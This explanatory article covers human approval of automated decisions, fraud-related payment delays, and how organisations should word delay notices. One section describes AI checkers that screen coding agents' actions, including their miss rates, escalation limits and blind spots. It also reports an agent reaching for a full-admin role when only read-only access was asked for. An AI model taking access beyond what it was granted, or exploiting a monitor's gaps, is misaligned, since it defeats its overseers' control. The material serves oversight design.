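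Exact matching can force repeated approvals for trivial changes. If an invoice is in dollars, its price in pounds may move by a few pence between approval and payment, and asking again each time would teach people to click without reading. The reviewer can instead approve a range that the software can enforce, such as "up to £1,450 to this supplier".

Article 5 also offers a precedent for approving a plan. One code can cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total and to the named payees. An employer can approve 40 salaries together, but adding a 41st person or raising the total invalidates the code. On a literal reading, the code would stay valid if someone moved £500 from one employee's pay to another's, because neither the total nor the list of names would change. An agent's plan should therefore fix the amount for each recipient.

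### Letting software clear routine actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that applies rules forbidding certain actions, then rules allowing others, and sends the rest to a person. With a coding agent, that person can still get hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have each put an AI checker between the rules and the person.

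In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project folder without a check. A second Claude model checks most other actions, including commands and requests to websites. By default, this second model blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and overwriting a project's shared history (a force-push).

A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Other blocks, called hard denies, apply even when the user asks for the exact action. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and organisations can add their own. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

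In Anthropic's earlier tests, checking in two stages led to both the low rate of false alarms and the 17% miss rate. The first stage, a quick yes-or-no filter tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed only 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered the blocked actions and cleared most of the harmless ones, but also some dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the added risk in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

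When the checker blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions herself. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question.

OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for the company's coding agent, Codex, which works inside a restricted environment called a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to go outside it for the other 720. A separate Codex agent approved 713 of these requests and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720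 times.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the checker | Reading files and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the checker receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus command output and the agent's visible messages |
| Limit on blocked actions | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
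| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions by hand | Codex stops its current work |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, a user can overrule a denial, but only for a single retry of the exact action that was denied. The checker also reviews the retry, and can refuse it if the organisation's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. The user's override resembles the single-use payment code, but is tied to a command instead of an amount and a payee.

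### Checkers with the same blind spots

One argument for these designs is that people review commands poorly. Anthropic's checker stopped many more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. It can also catch problems that a busy user might miss. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the checker caught the mismatch.

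However, the checker may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's checker normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's is itself a Codex agent. If Claude mistakes a live database for a test copy because of the database's name, another Claude model could easily do the same. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to make the same mistakes because they share much of their design and training. A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes, which is also true of the two people who verify a face match under EU law.

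Such pairings are common in programming. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted proposed code changes that an AI agent had written and an AI product had reviewed. In this group, GitHub's Copilot had reviewed 95.7% of its own changes, Codex 54.1%, and Claude Code only 0.5%.

Using a model from another company helps less than you might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The study tested forecasts rather than safety checks, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

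Song's main experiment is closer to checking. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

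The objection is most serious when a checker has only the agent's work to assess, but both of these checkers can also compare that work with the user's request. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, its checker had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user could easily have corrected that mistake because she knew what she had meant. This suggests that a checker should request the user's approval whenever an action is plainly dangerous and her consent is in doubt.

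Some of Anthropic's customers already follow its advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same before Claude posts comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, which makes the exceptions more believable. Users who might forget to leave auto mode can write a rule that always requires their approval for certain commands, even in that mode.

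### One approval screen, written twice

Both of these screens are for the £1,400 transfer to the builder, with invented details. The first is bad:

> **Suspicious payment detected**
>
> Our AI has rated this payment high risk (87 out of 100) and recommends that you refuse it.
>
> Buttons: *Accept recommendation* / *Override (give full reasons and notify your manager)*

The reviewer can't see how much money is involved or who would receive it. She reads the software's opinion before any evidence, and disagreeing takes more work and draws her manager's attention. She will probably refuse, and the builder will have to wait for his money.

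The second gives her something to judge:

A bank's review screen could ask the reviewer whether to release or refuse a £1,400.00 payment from Ellen Marsh to Harlow Building, account ending 4471, using details taken directly from the payment order. It explains that a released payment leaves within seconds and the bank may not be able to get it back, while refused money stays in her account and she can order the payment again. The screen lists the reasons for concern (she has never paid this account before, and her largest payment in the past year was £620) and the reasons the payment may be genuine (the name matches the account, she used her usual phone, and the receiving account is nine years old with no fraud reports). It also states that the payment's purpose is unknown and that the reviewer can call her on the number the bank has held since 2019. The reviewer can choose "Release £1,400.00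 to Harlow Building", "Refuse" or "Pass to the senior fraud manager", and must give a one-line reason for the choice. The screen then shows the risk score, and the reviewer can change the answer. A release covers this payment once and expires after ten minutes, or immediately if the amount or the account changes.

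## What the law says users must be told about a delay

While the bank's reviewer studies that screen, Ellen Marsh is waiting for her £1,400 to leave her account and may not know why it is delayed. British, EU and US federal law appear to impose no general duty to tell people that they are waiting for a person's approval. Some industries have their own rules on delays, data-protection law sets time limits for answering certain requests, and consumer law bans misleading statements. The rules on delays mostly apply when an organisation needs more time than its normal deadline allows, so an organisation that reviews a case slowly but finishes in time often owes no explanation.

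Few of these rules apply inside an organisation. If a coding agent waits two days for an engineer at the same company to approve a command, consumer law doesn't require anyone to explain the wait.

### How long a British bank may delay a payment

The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a British bank delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. By the end of the first business day, the normal deadline for payment, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may then delay the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or another relevant person and decide whether to pay.

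Suppose Marsh placed her order on a Thursday. By the end of Friday, the bank must either pay the builder's bank or have reasonable grounds for suspicion. If it has such grounds, it can make enquiries until the end of the following Wednesday. If it clears the payment on Monday morning, it has to send the money then, because the FCA does not allow a policy of always waiting until the fourth day. Orders placed outside working hours can take longer. A bank may treat an order made at 8 p.m. on a Friday as received on Monday, which moves the final deadline to Friday of that week.

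The rules cover sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts, but not card payments started by a shop. A larger business can agree with its bank that the rules won't apply, which removes both the business's right to a notice and the bank's power to delay.

The FCA describes reasonable grounds as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with an objective basis in fact. A payment does not meet this standard just because it is unusual, since many honest customers have no regular habits. The FCA's draft guidance included a list of warning signs, which it later removed. Some firms had objected that the list would go out of date and encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item, while others had wanted to keep it as protection against needless delays.

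A bank that sets its cut-off by cost may hold transfers that don't meet this test. The invented bank's cut-off is a 0.56% chance of fraud, which seems too low to be reasonable grounds for suspicion. The regulations give no percentage, so it is unclear whether even the average held transfer, with a 5% chance of fraud, meets the test.

The bank can still hold such transfers for a few hours, since that is within the normal deadline. To hold one longer, the bank needs facts about that particular payment, and the first review is the best chance to get them. If Marsh says the builder emailed her new account details yesterday, the bank has a concrete reason to suspect fraud. If she copied the details from an invoice he handed her in his yard, the bank probably has to send the payment.

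A backlog doesn't justify the longer delay either. The extra days are for contacting people, and if nobody has opened the case by Friday evening, the bank has little to rely on except a risk score. An escalation policy for British payments therefore needs an earlier final deadline for cases nobody has examined than for cases under investigation.

### What the British notice has to contain

A bank that uses the longer delay must tell the payer that her payment is delayed, why, and what the bank needs from her. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the business day after the order. The bank and the customer agree in advance on how it will notify her, so the notice could be a message in the bank's app. The FCA says the notice should give the grounds for suspicion in enough detail for the payer to understand the risk, even if the bank has no questions for her. For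 example, a victim may recognise the scam if she learns that other customers have reported the account she is paying.

Neither the regulations nor the guidance requires the bank to say that a person is reviewing the payment or when the delay is expected to end, although the bank always knows the latest possible end date. The FCA does expect the bank to tell the customer its decision, and says the customer will probably need a way to reach a person, such as a phone line or a branch.

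Her payment left at 10.37 on the morning she ordered it, well within the normal deadline. A bank must send a notice when it relies on the longer delay, so on the natural reading it did not have to send one for her 23-minute wait. If the bank had refused the payment, other rules would have required it to tell her and, if possible, give its reasons.

The regulations don't require anyone to tell the builder of a payment app that a payment has been delayed. During the FCA's consultation, some firms said this can cause problems when a customer uses an app to pay a shop straight from a bank account. The shop sees no money, assumes the sale has fallen through and keeps the goods, and then the payment arrives days later. These firms wanted banks to be required to tell the app's builder about the delay. Others replied that this would add work during a short investigation and might alert a customer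 under suspicion. The FCA did not impose the duty, but it encourages the sending and receiving banks to share information with each other.

### When an explanation would be illegal

The duty to notify the payer does not apply to the extent that complying would be unlawful. The main example is tipping off, an offence under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. A bank employee who reveals that the bank has reported suspected money laundering can face up to two years in prison if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation.

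The exception lets the bank leave out only what would be unlawful to disclose. Suppose the bank has reported the account that was due to receive a customer's money. It may still be lawful to tell her that the bank has delayed the payment and wants to see the invoice, and if so, the bank should tell her. Staff who aren't sure what they can lawfully say will probably say as little as they can. The customer then can't tell whether the law prevents the bank from explaining or the bank hasn't bothered.

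The FCA also says that a bank should not send the notice if its enquiries lead it to suspect that the payer is part of the fraud. These regulations allow a delay only if the bank suspects someone other than the payer of dishonesty, so a bank that suspects only the payer needs another legal basis for holding the payment, such as money-laundering law.

### Who pays for the delay

The bank must repay charges and interest caused by the longer delay even if it eventually refuses the payment. If it delays a customer's payment to her credit card company, which then adds a £12 late fee and £9 in interest, the bank owes her £21. If a delayed payment to a builder loses her the slot and the next builder charges £300 more, the regulations don't entitle her to the extra £300. The FCA considers that the delayed money should stay in her account and keep earning any interest due, although she can't spend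 it.

Many late payments lead to no fee or interest, so this duty gives banks only a weak reason to hurry.

### Payment friction and the fall in scams

Frontier Economics evaluated Britain's policies on authorised push payment fraud for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) and reported in mid-2026. Banks and other payment firms told its researchers that they had introduced more warnings, questions, delays and freezes. They used these mostly on riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or foreign accounts, and on customers who seemed vulnerable. One firm held more payments after the policy began, but said it had since become faster at resolving them and was stopping fewer genuine ones. Another worried that stopping a business customer's payroll could leave staff unpaid.

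The evaluation could not establish how many honest people had their payments delayed, or for how long, because firms did not provide comparable figures on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were genuine. This was even though the FCA had said in November 2024 that firms should record the length of each delay under the new rules and whether the payment went ahead. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, but someone whose payment arrives two days late has little reason to complain formally. Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, handled 12% more payments in the year after October 2024, so friction doesn't seem to have driven people away from it.

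The value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' evaluation. UK Finance reported a rise in claims in 2025, but it counts a case when the bank closes it, whereas the evaluation counts a scam when it happens. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to report them, so the evaluation provides little evidence about those scams yet.

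Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a presentation of the results, does not show whether the power to delay payments reduced fraud, because it lists the delay law as out of scope. The power began in October 2024, the same month as the evaluation's period of lower fraud, but the main policy under study, the duty to reimburse victims, had started 23 days earlier. Firms also improved their monitoring, their warnings and their checks on accounts that receive money. The reimbursement duty applied to all firms at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

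Frontier Economics concludes that reimbursement was a key driver of the fall in fraud, partly because it fell most at the firms where it had been highest. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next, so some of this pattern may be chance.

Even if reimbursement motivated firms to cut losses, holding payments may have been one of the ways they did it. One firm said the new duty had led it to introduce machine-learning models, holds on riskier payments, better monitoring of incoming money, clearer name-check messages and more customer education. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, but this doesn't show how much the holds contributed.

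The evaluation estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, but does not include a monetary value for customers' waiting time. If each wait cost an honest customer £3, as in the invented bank example, just under six million extra holds a year would cancel out the £17 million benefit. That is roughly one in a thousand of the more than five billion payments Faster Payments carries each year. The real average cost could be much lower or higher than £3.

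### Notices in other industries

Most other notice rules also begin with a deadline. The table adds five rules to the British payment rule, four from American law and one from EU data-protection law. ERISA is the federal law on benefits that American employers provide.

| Rule | When the organisation must send a notice | Deadline for the notice | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payments | The bank suspects fraud by a third party and needs longer than the normal limit | End of the business day after the order | The delay, the reasons, and anything the payer must do |
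| US cheque holds (Regulation CC) | The bank uses an exception that lets it hold a deposit for longer | At the time of the deposit; if that isn't possible, usually the next business day | Account, date, amount delayed, reason, and when the money will be available |
| US credit applications (Regulation B) | The application is incomplete and the lender wants more information instead of deciding | 30 days after the application | What is missing, when the applicant must supply it, and that the lender will otherwise drop the application |
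| US employer benefit claims (ERISA) | The plan needs more time for reasons beyond its control | Before the first limit ends: 15 days for a planned treatment, 30 for a past one, 45 for disability | The circumstances and the expected decision date |
| US private Medicare plans, treatment requests | The plan extends the seven-day limit for a routine request | When it extends the limit | The reasons, and the right to a fast-track complaint |
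| GDPR requests, Article 12(3) | The organisation needs more than a month because of the complexity or number of requests | Within a month of the request | The extension and the reasons |

None of these rules requires the organisation to say that a person is reviewing the case. The cheque rule is the most useful to someone who has to plan around a delay. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the notice must state the period within which the customer will be able to withdraw the money. A customer who learns on Monday that she can't use her deposit until the following Tuesday can ask her landlord for another week. If the bank holds the deposit because it doubts the cheque will clear, and doesn't give her notice when she makes the deposit, she can usually avoid or recover overdraft fees caused by the hold, provided the cheque clears.

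A benefit plan must also tell a claimant when it expects to decide. If a disability plan needs longer, it must explain which questions remain unresolved and what information would settle them, and give the claimant at least 45 days to supply it. That explanation comes close to telling her why the reviewer can't decide yet.

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and it can't extend that deadline by sending a notice. But the lender still complies if a loan officer first opens the file on day 29 and the applicant hears nothing until the decision that afternoon.

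Since January 2026, private Medicare plans have had seven calendar days to decide routine treatment requests, down from 14. They have 72 hours to decide urgent requests. A plan can extend the seven-day limit by up to 14 days in limited circumstances, for instance if evidence from a doctor outside its network might change a refusal. If the plan misses its deadline, the patient can treat that as a refusal and appeal, even if she receives no notice.

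An organisation whose only reason for delay is a shortage of reviewers would struggle to use most of these extensions. A benefit plan would have to argue that its own staffing was beyond its control. Under the GDPR, the organisation would have to point to the complexity or number of the requests, so a colleague's holiday would not qualify. These limits probably help people who are waiting more than the notices do, because they force the organisation to decide.

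American online shops must follow a rule on shipping delays that is the same whatever the cause, so it can apply when a shop holds an order for a fraud check. If the shop can't send the goods by the date it promised, or within 30 days if it gave no date, it must offer the customer a choice between waiting and cancelling for a refund. If the new date is no more than 30 days after the old one, the shop can treat silence as agreement to wait. For a longer or indefinite delay, it generally needs the customer's consent.

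### Held payments under the EU's planned law

The EU is about to replace its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which would require banks to make delays that British law only permits. Under the compromise text of April 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a bank must suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it has such reasons and pays anyway, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank must also prove that it followed the rule.

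This gives banks a strong reason to suspend payments when in doubt. But the text, like the British guidance, states that an unusual payment alone does not justify a suspension. Neither does a mismatch between the payee's name and account. Without a legal ground, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the conditions in the customer's contract.

For an ordinary transfer, the bank must tell the payer without undue delay what information or action it needs, and give her enough information to understand the risk. She must be able to contact the bank at any time, and it must make all reasonable efforts to reach her by the end of the next business day. If she hasn't answered by then, the bank must decide using what it already knows. If it refuses the transfer, it must give her specific reasons and may not charge her a fee. The text has no equivalent of the British four-day limit.

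For an instant transfer, the bank doesn't have to notify the payer of the suspension, but it must tell her about a refusal within ten seconds of receiving her order. No reviewer could read the case that fast, so software has to decide whether to pay or refuse. The payer can speak to a person afterwards and place the order again. A bank that wanted human approval for risky payments would have to persuade customers to send them by the slower method.

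The receiving bank may also return a payment that it has good reason to think is fraudulent, and must return it if the evidence is clear and incontrovertible. The payer's bank must then tell her, free of charge, that fraud-prevention measures stopped the payment.

The same text would create a delay with no reviewer. When a customer raises her spending limit remotely, the new limit would take effect after four hours unless she has changed or switched off the delay. The bank would have to notify her as soon as she asks for the increase and again when the four hours are over.

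None of this is law yet. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October. According to The Paypers (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. Parliament can still reject or amend the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members. If it approves the regulation and publication follows early in 2027, the main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

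### What data-protection and AI notices cover

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's personal data must tell them, among other things, what it will use the data for, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also disclose that it does so, give a meaningful explanation of the logic involved, and describe the likely consequences. The GDPR doesn't require it to say how long a decision will take. Organisations usually put all this in a privacy notice, which a customer may have accepted years before their payment was delayed.

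Adding a reviewer can reduce what the organisation has to explain. If the reviewer really influences the decision, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the duty to explain the software's logic may not apply. A loan applicant whose file goes to a loan officer could therefore receive less information about the software than an applicant with the same score whom the software refused outright.

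A customer can also ask for a copy of her data, which might include the reviewer's notes. But the organisation normally has a month to reply, so the answer could arrive weeks after the delay ended. A bank may also be able to withhold some of the data to protect a fraud investigation.

The GDPR comes closest to requiring a notice about human review when someone has asked for that review, for instance after a lender's software refused her a loan. Article 12(3) also covers this request. If the case is so complex that the lender needs more than a month, it can take up to two further months, but it must tell her about the extension and give its reasons within the first month. She already knows she is waiting for a person because she asked for one, so she mainly learns from the notice why the review is taking so long.

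The EU's AI Act requires several notices, but none about delays. Since August 2026, companies that provide chatbots have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. A bank that used a chatbot to explain a delayed payment would have to disclose that the chatbot was an AI system, but not that a human reviewer was causing the delay.

The other notices concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An employer will have to tell applicants that it is using such a system. If a decision based on the system's output significantly harms an applicant, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Like the duties on human oversight in Article 14, these notices will have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, they won't require an employer to explain why an application has been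 with a recruiter for three weeks.

The EU's Digital Services Act can apply while a user waits for human review. A platform that hides a user's post because it may break the rules generally has to tell the user why by the time the restriction starts, and say whether it used automated means to reach the decision. That would probably cover a post hidden while a moderator considers it, although the platform doesn't have to mention the moderator.

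### False reasons and misleading silence

An organisation with no duty to explain a delay can still break the law by explaining it falsely. Britain, the EU and the United States all ban misleading commercial practices. The tests differ in detail, but all depend roughly on whether false or missing information is likely to affect an ordinary customer's decisions. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the British rules, without going to court first.

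Suppose a bank delays a customer's £2,000 payment because it suspects the recipient is a fraudster, but tells her the cause is "a technical problem". That false reason may lead her to send the money from an account at another bank and lose it. If she had known about the suspicion, she might not have sent it. A bank that can't lawfully reveal its suspicion can say less, but it isn't entitled to invent a technical fault.

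Failing to mention a delay is harder to challenge, because the customer has to show that the missing information mattered. If a shop promises to deliver a birthday present on Friday but knows that its fraud team won't look at the order until Monday, the information matters because the customer could have bought the present elsewhere. A 20-minute wait would rarely change what anyone did, so failing to mention it is unlikely to break these rules.

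The same laws apply to claims about the reviewer. A message that "a specialist is reviewing your payment" may reassure a customer enough that she doesn't call the bank. If nobody will look at the case until Monday, the message is false, and she may lose a weekend she could have used to arrange another way to pay.

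## Writing a delay notice

The bank should begin a delay notice by telling the customer that it has not sent the money yet. No law required the bank to tell Ellen Marsh about her 23-minute wait, but a customer who hears nothing may make an expensive mistake. She may think the payment failed and send it again from another account, or think it worked and tell the builder to look for the money.

A delay notice should tell the user that a person has to decide, roughly why, when to expect an answer, and the latest it could arrive. It should also say what she can do in the meantime, how to reach someone, and whether staff will read her data. Designers easily forget to mention staff access. A manager who approves an AI assistant's email may be able to read the whole conversation behind it, including a remark about the user's health.

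All this won't fit in a text message. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, which is under review after the change in British law, recommends layered notices for automated decisions, and these would suit delays too. The text message can say what has not happened, when the customer will hear and what she should do, and link to the rest. The guidance also includes a sample refusal letter that lists documents likely to help an appeal. A similar list in a delay notice would let a customer find documents, such as an invoice, while she waits.

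### When to tell people

A warning about delays is more useful on the payment screen than in the terms and conditions, because few customers read the terms, and a customer who is still making the payment can change her plans. The warning could read, "We sometimes check first payments to a new account. If this money must arrive today, please send it before 3 p.m." Any warning about who may read her data also has to appear here, before she types anything she would rather keep private.

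The software should send the main notice as soon as it holds the action. *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (Maister, 1985) describes a walk-in clinic where a nurse recorded each patient's symptoms on arrival. Patients waited just as long for treatment, but surveys showed they were pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister thinks people who are waiting fear they have been forgotten. A prompt notice can remove that fear.

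If the bank is going to miss the time it gave, it should send another notice before that time passes. Maister observes that people who arrive half an hour early for an appointment wait contentedly until the scheduled time, but grow annoyed within ten minutes after it passes.

### Stating an honest time

With four reviewers, the average held transfer at the invented bank takes 27 minutes, including the review. A notice that gave this average would be wrong for more than a third of customers. Extending the earlier queueing formula to include the review gives these figures:

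| Time stated in the notice | Share of customers who wait longer | Customers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (the median) | 50% | 150 |
| 27 minutes (the average) | 38% | 113 |
| 32 minutes | 30% | 90 |
| 59 minutes | 10% | 30 |
| 1 hour 54 minutes | 1% | 3 |

The bank can honestly write "we decide nine in ten of these payments within an hour". If it added a fifth reviewer, it could say "within 20 minutes".

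An organisation with good records can skip the formula. It can list last month's cases from the shortest wait to the longest, measured from the hold to the decision, and find the case nine-tenths of the way down. The list must include cases that are still open, because these are often the slowest. If the bank held 300 transfers and has decided 290, it should normally look at the 270th case, not the 261st. It should also calculate separate times for nights and weekends, because an estimate of one hour may be far too short for a payment held at 6 p.m. on Friday.

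Quoting a time that nine in ten waits will not exceed is a compromise, and a hospital experiment suggests that a shorter estimate might please people more. In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) gave patients personal estimates of their wait. Patients who were told the median were no more satisfied than those who were given no estimate. Satisfaction rose most when staff gave a time that seven in ten waits would not exceed, and rose less when they gave one that nine in ten would not exceed. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike waiting longer than expected more than they like waiting less, but a very long estimate discourages them from the start.

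According to Northwestern University's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022), staff used one type of message a week for four weeks, so differences between the weeks may explain part of the result. Satisfaction is also not the only aim, because a customer deciding whether to send the builder home needs a time she can rely on. If the bank quoted 32 minutes, it would let down 90 people a day.

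Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* reports Debo's worry that patients will eventually learn to subtract the padding from wait estimates. This is a good reason to state the odds along with the time. A customer who has noticed that most checks take 20 minutes may start to see "your wait will be an hour" as a trick, but "nine in ten checks finish within an hour" is still true.

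The latest time given in the notice comes from the escalation policy, not from past waits. The bank can promise that time only if a set outcome takes effect then, even an automatic refusal, and the notice should include that outcome.

The bank should recalculate the wait before sending a second notice. On the same assumptions, a customer whose case is still open after an hour will wait another 24 minutes on average, and nine in ten such customers will have an answer within another 55 minutes. The second notice should therefore quote another hour. Maister's example of what to avoid is the pilot who keeps announcing "only a few more minutes".

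### Research on explaining a wait

Maister proposed that waits feel longer when they are uncertain, unexplained or unfair, or when people are anxious. For example, a patient who hears that the doctor is running 30 minutes late is annoyed and then settles down, while one who hears that the doctor will be free soon stays nervous and is afraid to leave. These ideas are plausible and have influenced many later studies, but Maister supported them with anecdotes and offered them for testing.

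*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) tested whether people value a service more when they can see it working. In the first of five experiments, 266 people searched for flights on a simulated travel site. Most waited 10 to 60 seconds, watching a progress bar either alone or with a running list of the airlines being searched. All received the same flights. Those who saw the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for the others.

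In another experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one of which gave instant results. When the slower site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. In a third experiment, listing the sites to be searched before the search began helped less than showing the search in progress.

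The results suggest that a bank should show a held payment moving through its stages, but two of them are reasons for caution. Whether the travel site searched three sources or 36 had no significant effect on how much people valued it, so a display of effort can impress customers even when little work was done. A bank would exploit this if it showed an animation of "checks in progress" for a case nobody had opened. In the last experiment, which used a simulated dating site, when the site offered an unattractive match after 15 seconds, people who had watched it work rated it 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had seen only a progress bar. Customers whose payments the bank refuses may react the same way to a detailed account of its efforts.

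These waits lasted a minute at most, and nobody had a house deposit at stake. The research also doesn't justify slowing a service down. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. An identical answer won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. But across 324,029 conversations, visitors gave no detectable extra credit to answers slowed by congestion, and each doubling of the first wait cut the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points.

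People may also misinterpret a silent delay. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) delayed an AI assistant's replies by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and about 31% of participants interpreted the delay as the AI deliberating. Someone whose assistant has stopped for a manager's approval could easily think the same and keep waiting at the screen.

The most relevant study for a bank took place at an American credit union. In *When Self-Service Backfires*, Kinch describes an experiment run with Ryan Buell, who also worked on the travel-site experiments. They randomly assigned more than 300 loan applicants to three groups. One group heard nothing until the decision, another received text messages about the review's progress, and the third received the same messages with a loan officer's phone number and an invitation to call. The messages alone did slightly worse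 than silence, but with about 100 people in each group, the difference could be chance. Adding the phone number raised the share of approved applicants who took the loan from 64% to 80%.

A follow-up study suggested that updates can make people more anxious by reminding them that someone is judging them, so a bank should avoid sending "we are still reviewing your payment" every ten minutes when it has nothing to add. In the laboratory experiments, having the chance to talk to someone helped people, even though few used it. A bank could therefore offer a phone number without needing many more staff to answer it.

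The content of an update probably matters too. Westphal et al. (2022) tested messages that gave emergency department patients both the steps ahead and expected waiting times, and found that patients' sense of understanding and progress was important. "Next, a reviewer may call you about the invoice" gives a customer a better sense of both than "your payment is in progress".

### Reasons a fraudster could use

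A victim may read the bank's delay notice aloud to a scammer on the phone. If the bank explains that the receiving account is a week old and that screen-sharing software is running on the victim's phone, the scammer learns what to change next time. The bank can instead describe the scam: "Criminals sometimes pose as bank staff and ask people to move money. Has anyone phoned you about this payment?" This might prompt the victim to hang up, and it doesn't reveal what the bank detected.

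If the bank uses the longer delay that British law allows, it has to be more specific about its suspicions. A reviewer can explain them by phone, after asking whether anyone else is on another line or in the room.

The notice should also ask the customer not to send the money another way. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim who trusts the fraudster may go to another bank after a refusal. The final guidance confirms that the rules on delays don't stop a bank from trying to dissuade her from paying.

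Sometimes the bank suspects the customer, or the law forbids it to reveal what it has reported. If everyone else gets a detailed reason, a criminal who gets a vague notice can guess that something is wrong. The bank can reduce this risk by automatically sending the same general message for every held transfer before a reviewer opens the case, so the message can't reveal what the reviewer finds. Staff who answer the phone need equally neutral wording, and the bank's lawyers still have to decide what any later message may contain.

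General wording also avoids accusing people, since nearly all the customers whose transfers the bank holds are honest or victims. "We are checking this payment before we send it" describes the payment, while "We have detected suspicious activity on your account" sounds like an accusation. Adding that most checked payments are genuine, though true and kindly meant, could lead a victim to think the bank has confirmed that hers is too.

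### Claiming that a person is involved

The bank's software can detect when a reviewer opens a case, so the message can then change from "waiting for a reviewer" to "a reviewer is looking at this." If the deadline passes and the software declines the payment by default, the bank should tell the customer that nobody reviewed it.

Companies have a commercial incentive to claim human review falsely, because they could gain some of the trust it brings without paying a reviewer. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which customers of a large German savings bank received advice on investing in personal loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when it came from a banker who had the final say over an AI system's advice than when it came from the AI system alone. They followed the joint advice about as closely when the researchers labelled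 it as the banker's own. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust, and found no evidence that people expected better advice.

Claiming human oversight doesn't always help, however. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight* (2026), people read the same investment report under different labels and found it least credible when it was labeled as the work of a human-supervised AI system. The differences were small and did not affect how people invested. In a second experiment, credibility depended mainly on whether readers believed that someone competent had checked the report. "A fraud specialist will decide" may therefore reassure people more than "our AI operates with human oversight", provided that it is true.

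### Whether to reveal the threshold

Telling people the rule lets them plan. A buyer who knows that her bank reviews large payments to new accounts can send her deposit a day early. Knowing the rule also helps people challenge mistakes. If an employer reviews expense claims above £1,000 but holds one for £980, an employee who knows the threshold can point out the error.

Keeping a fixed limit secret gives less protection than it seems to. If the limit is somewhere below £5,000, a fraudster can find it to within £100 in six test payments by halving the range each time. A risk score that combines many signs is much harder to discover this way, so keeping it secret gives more protection.

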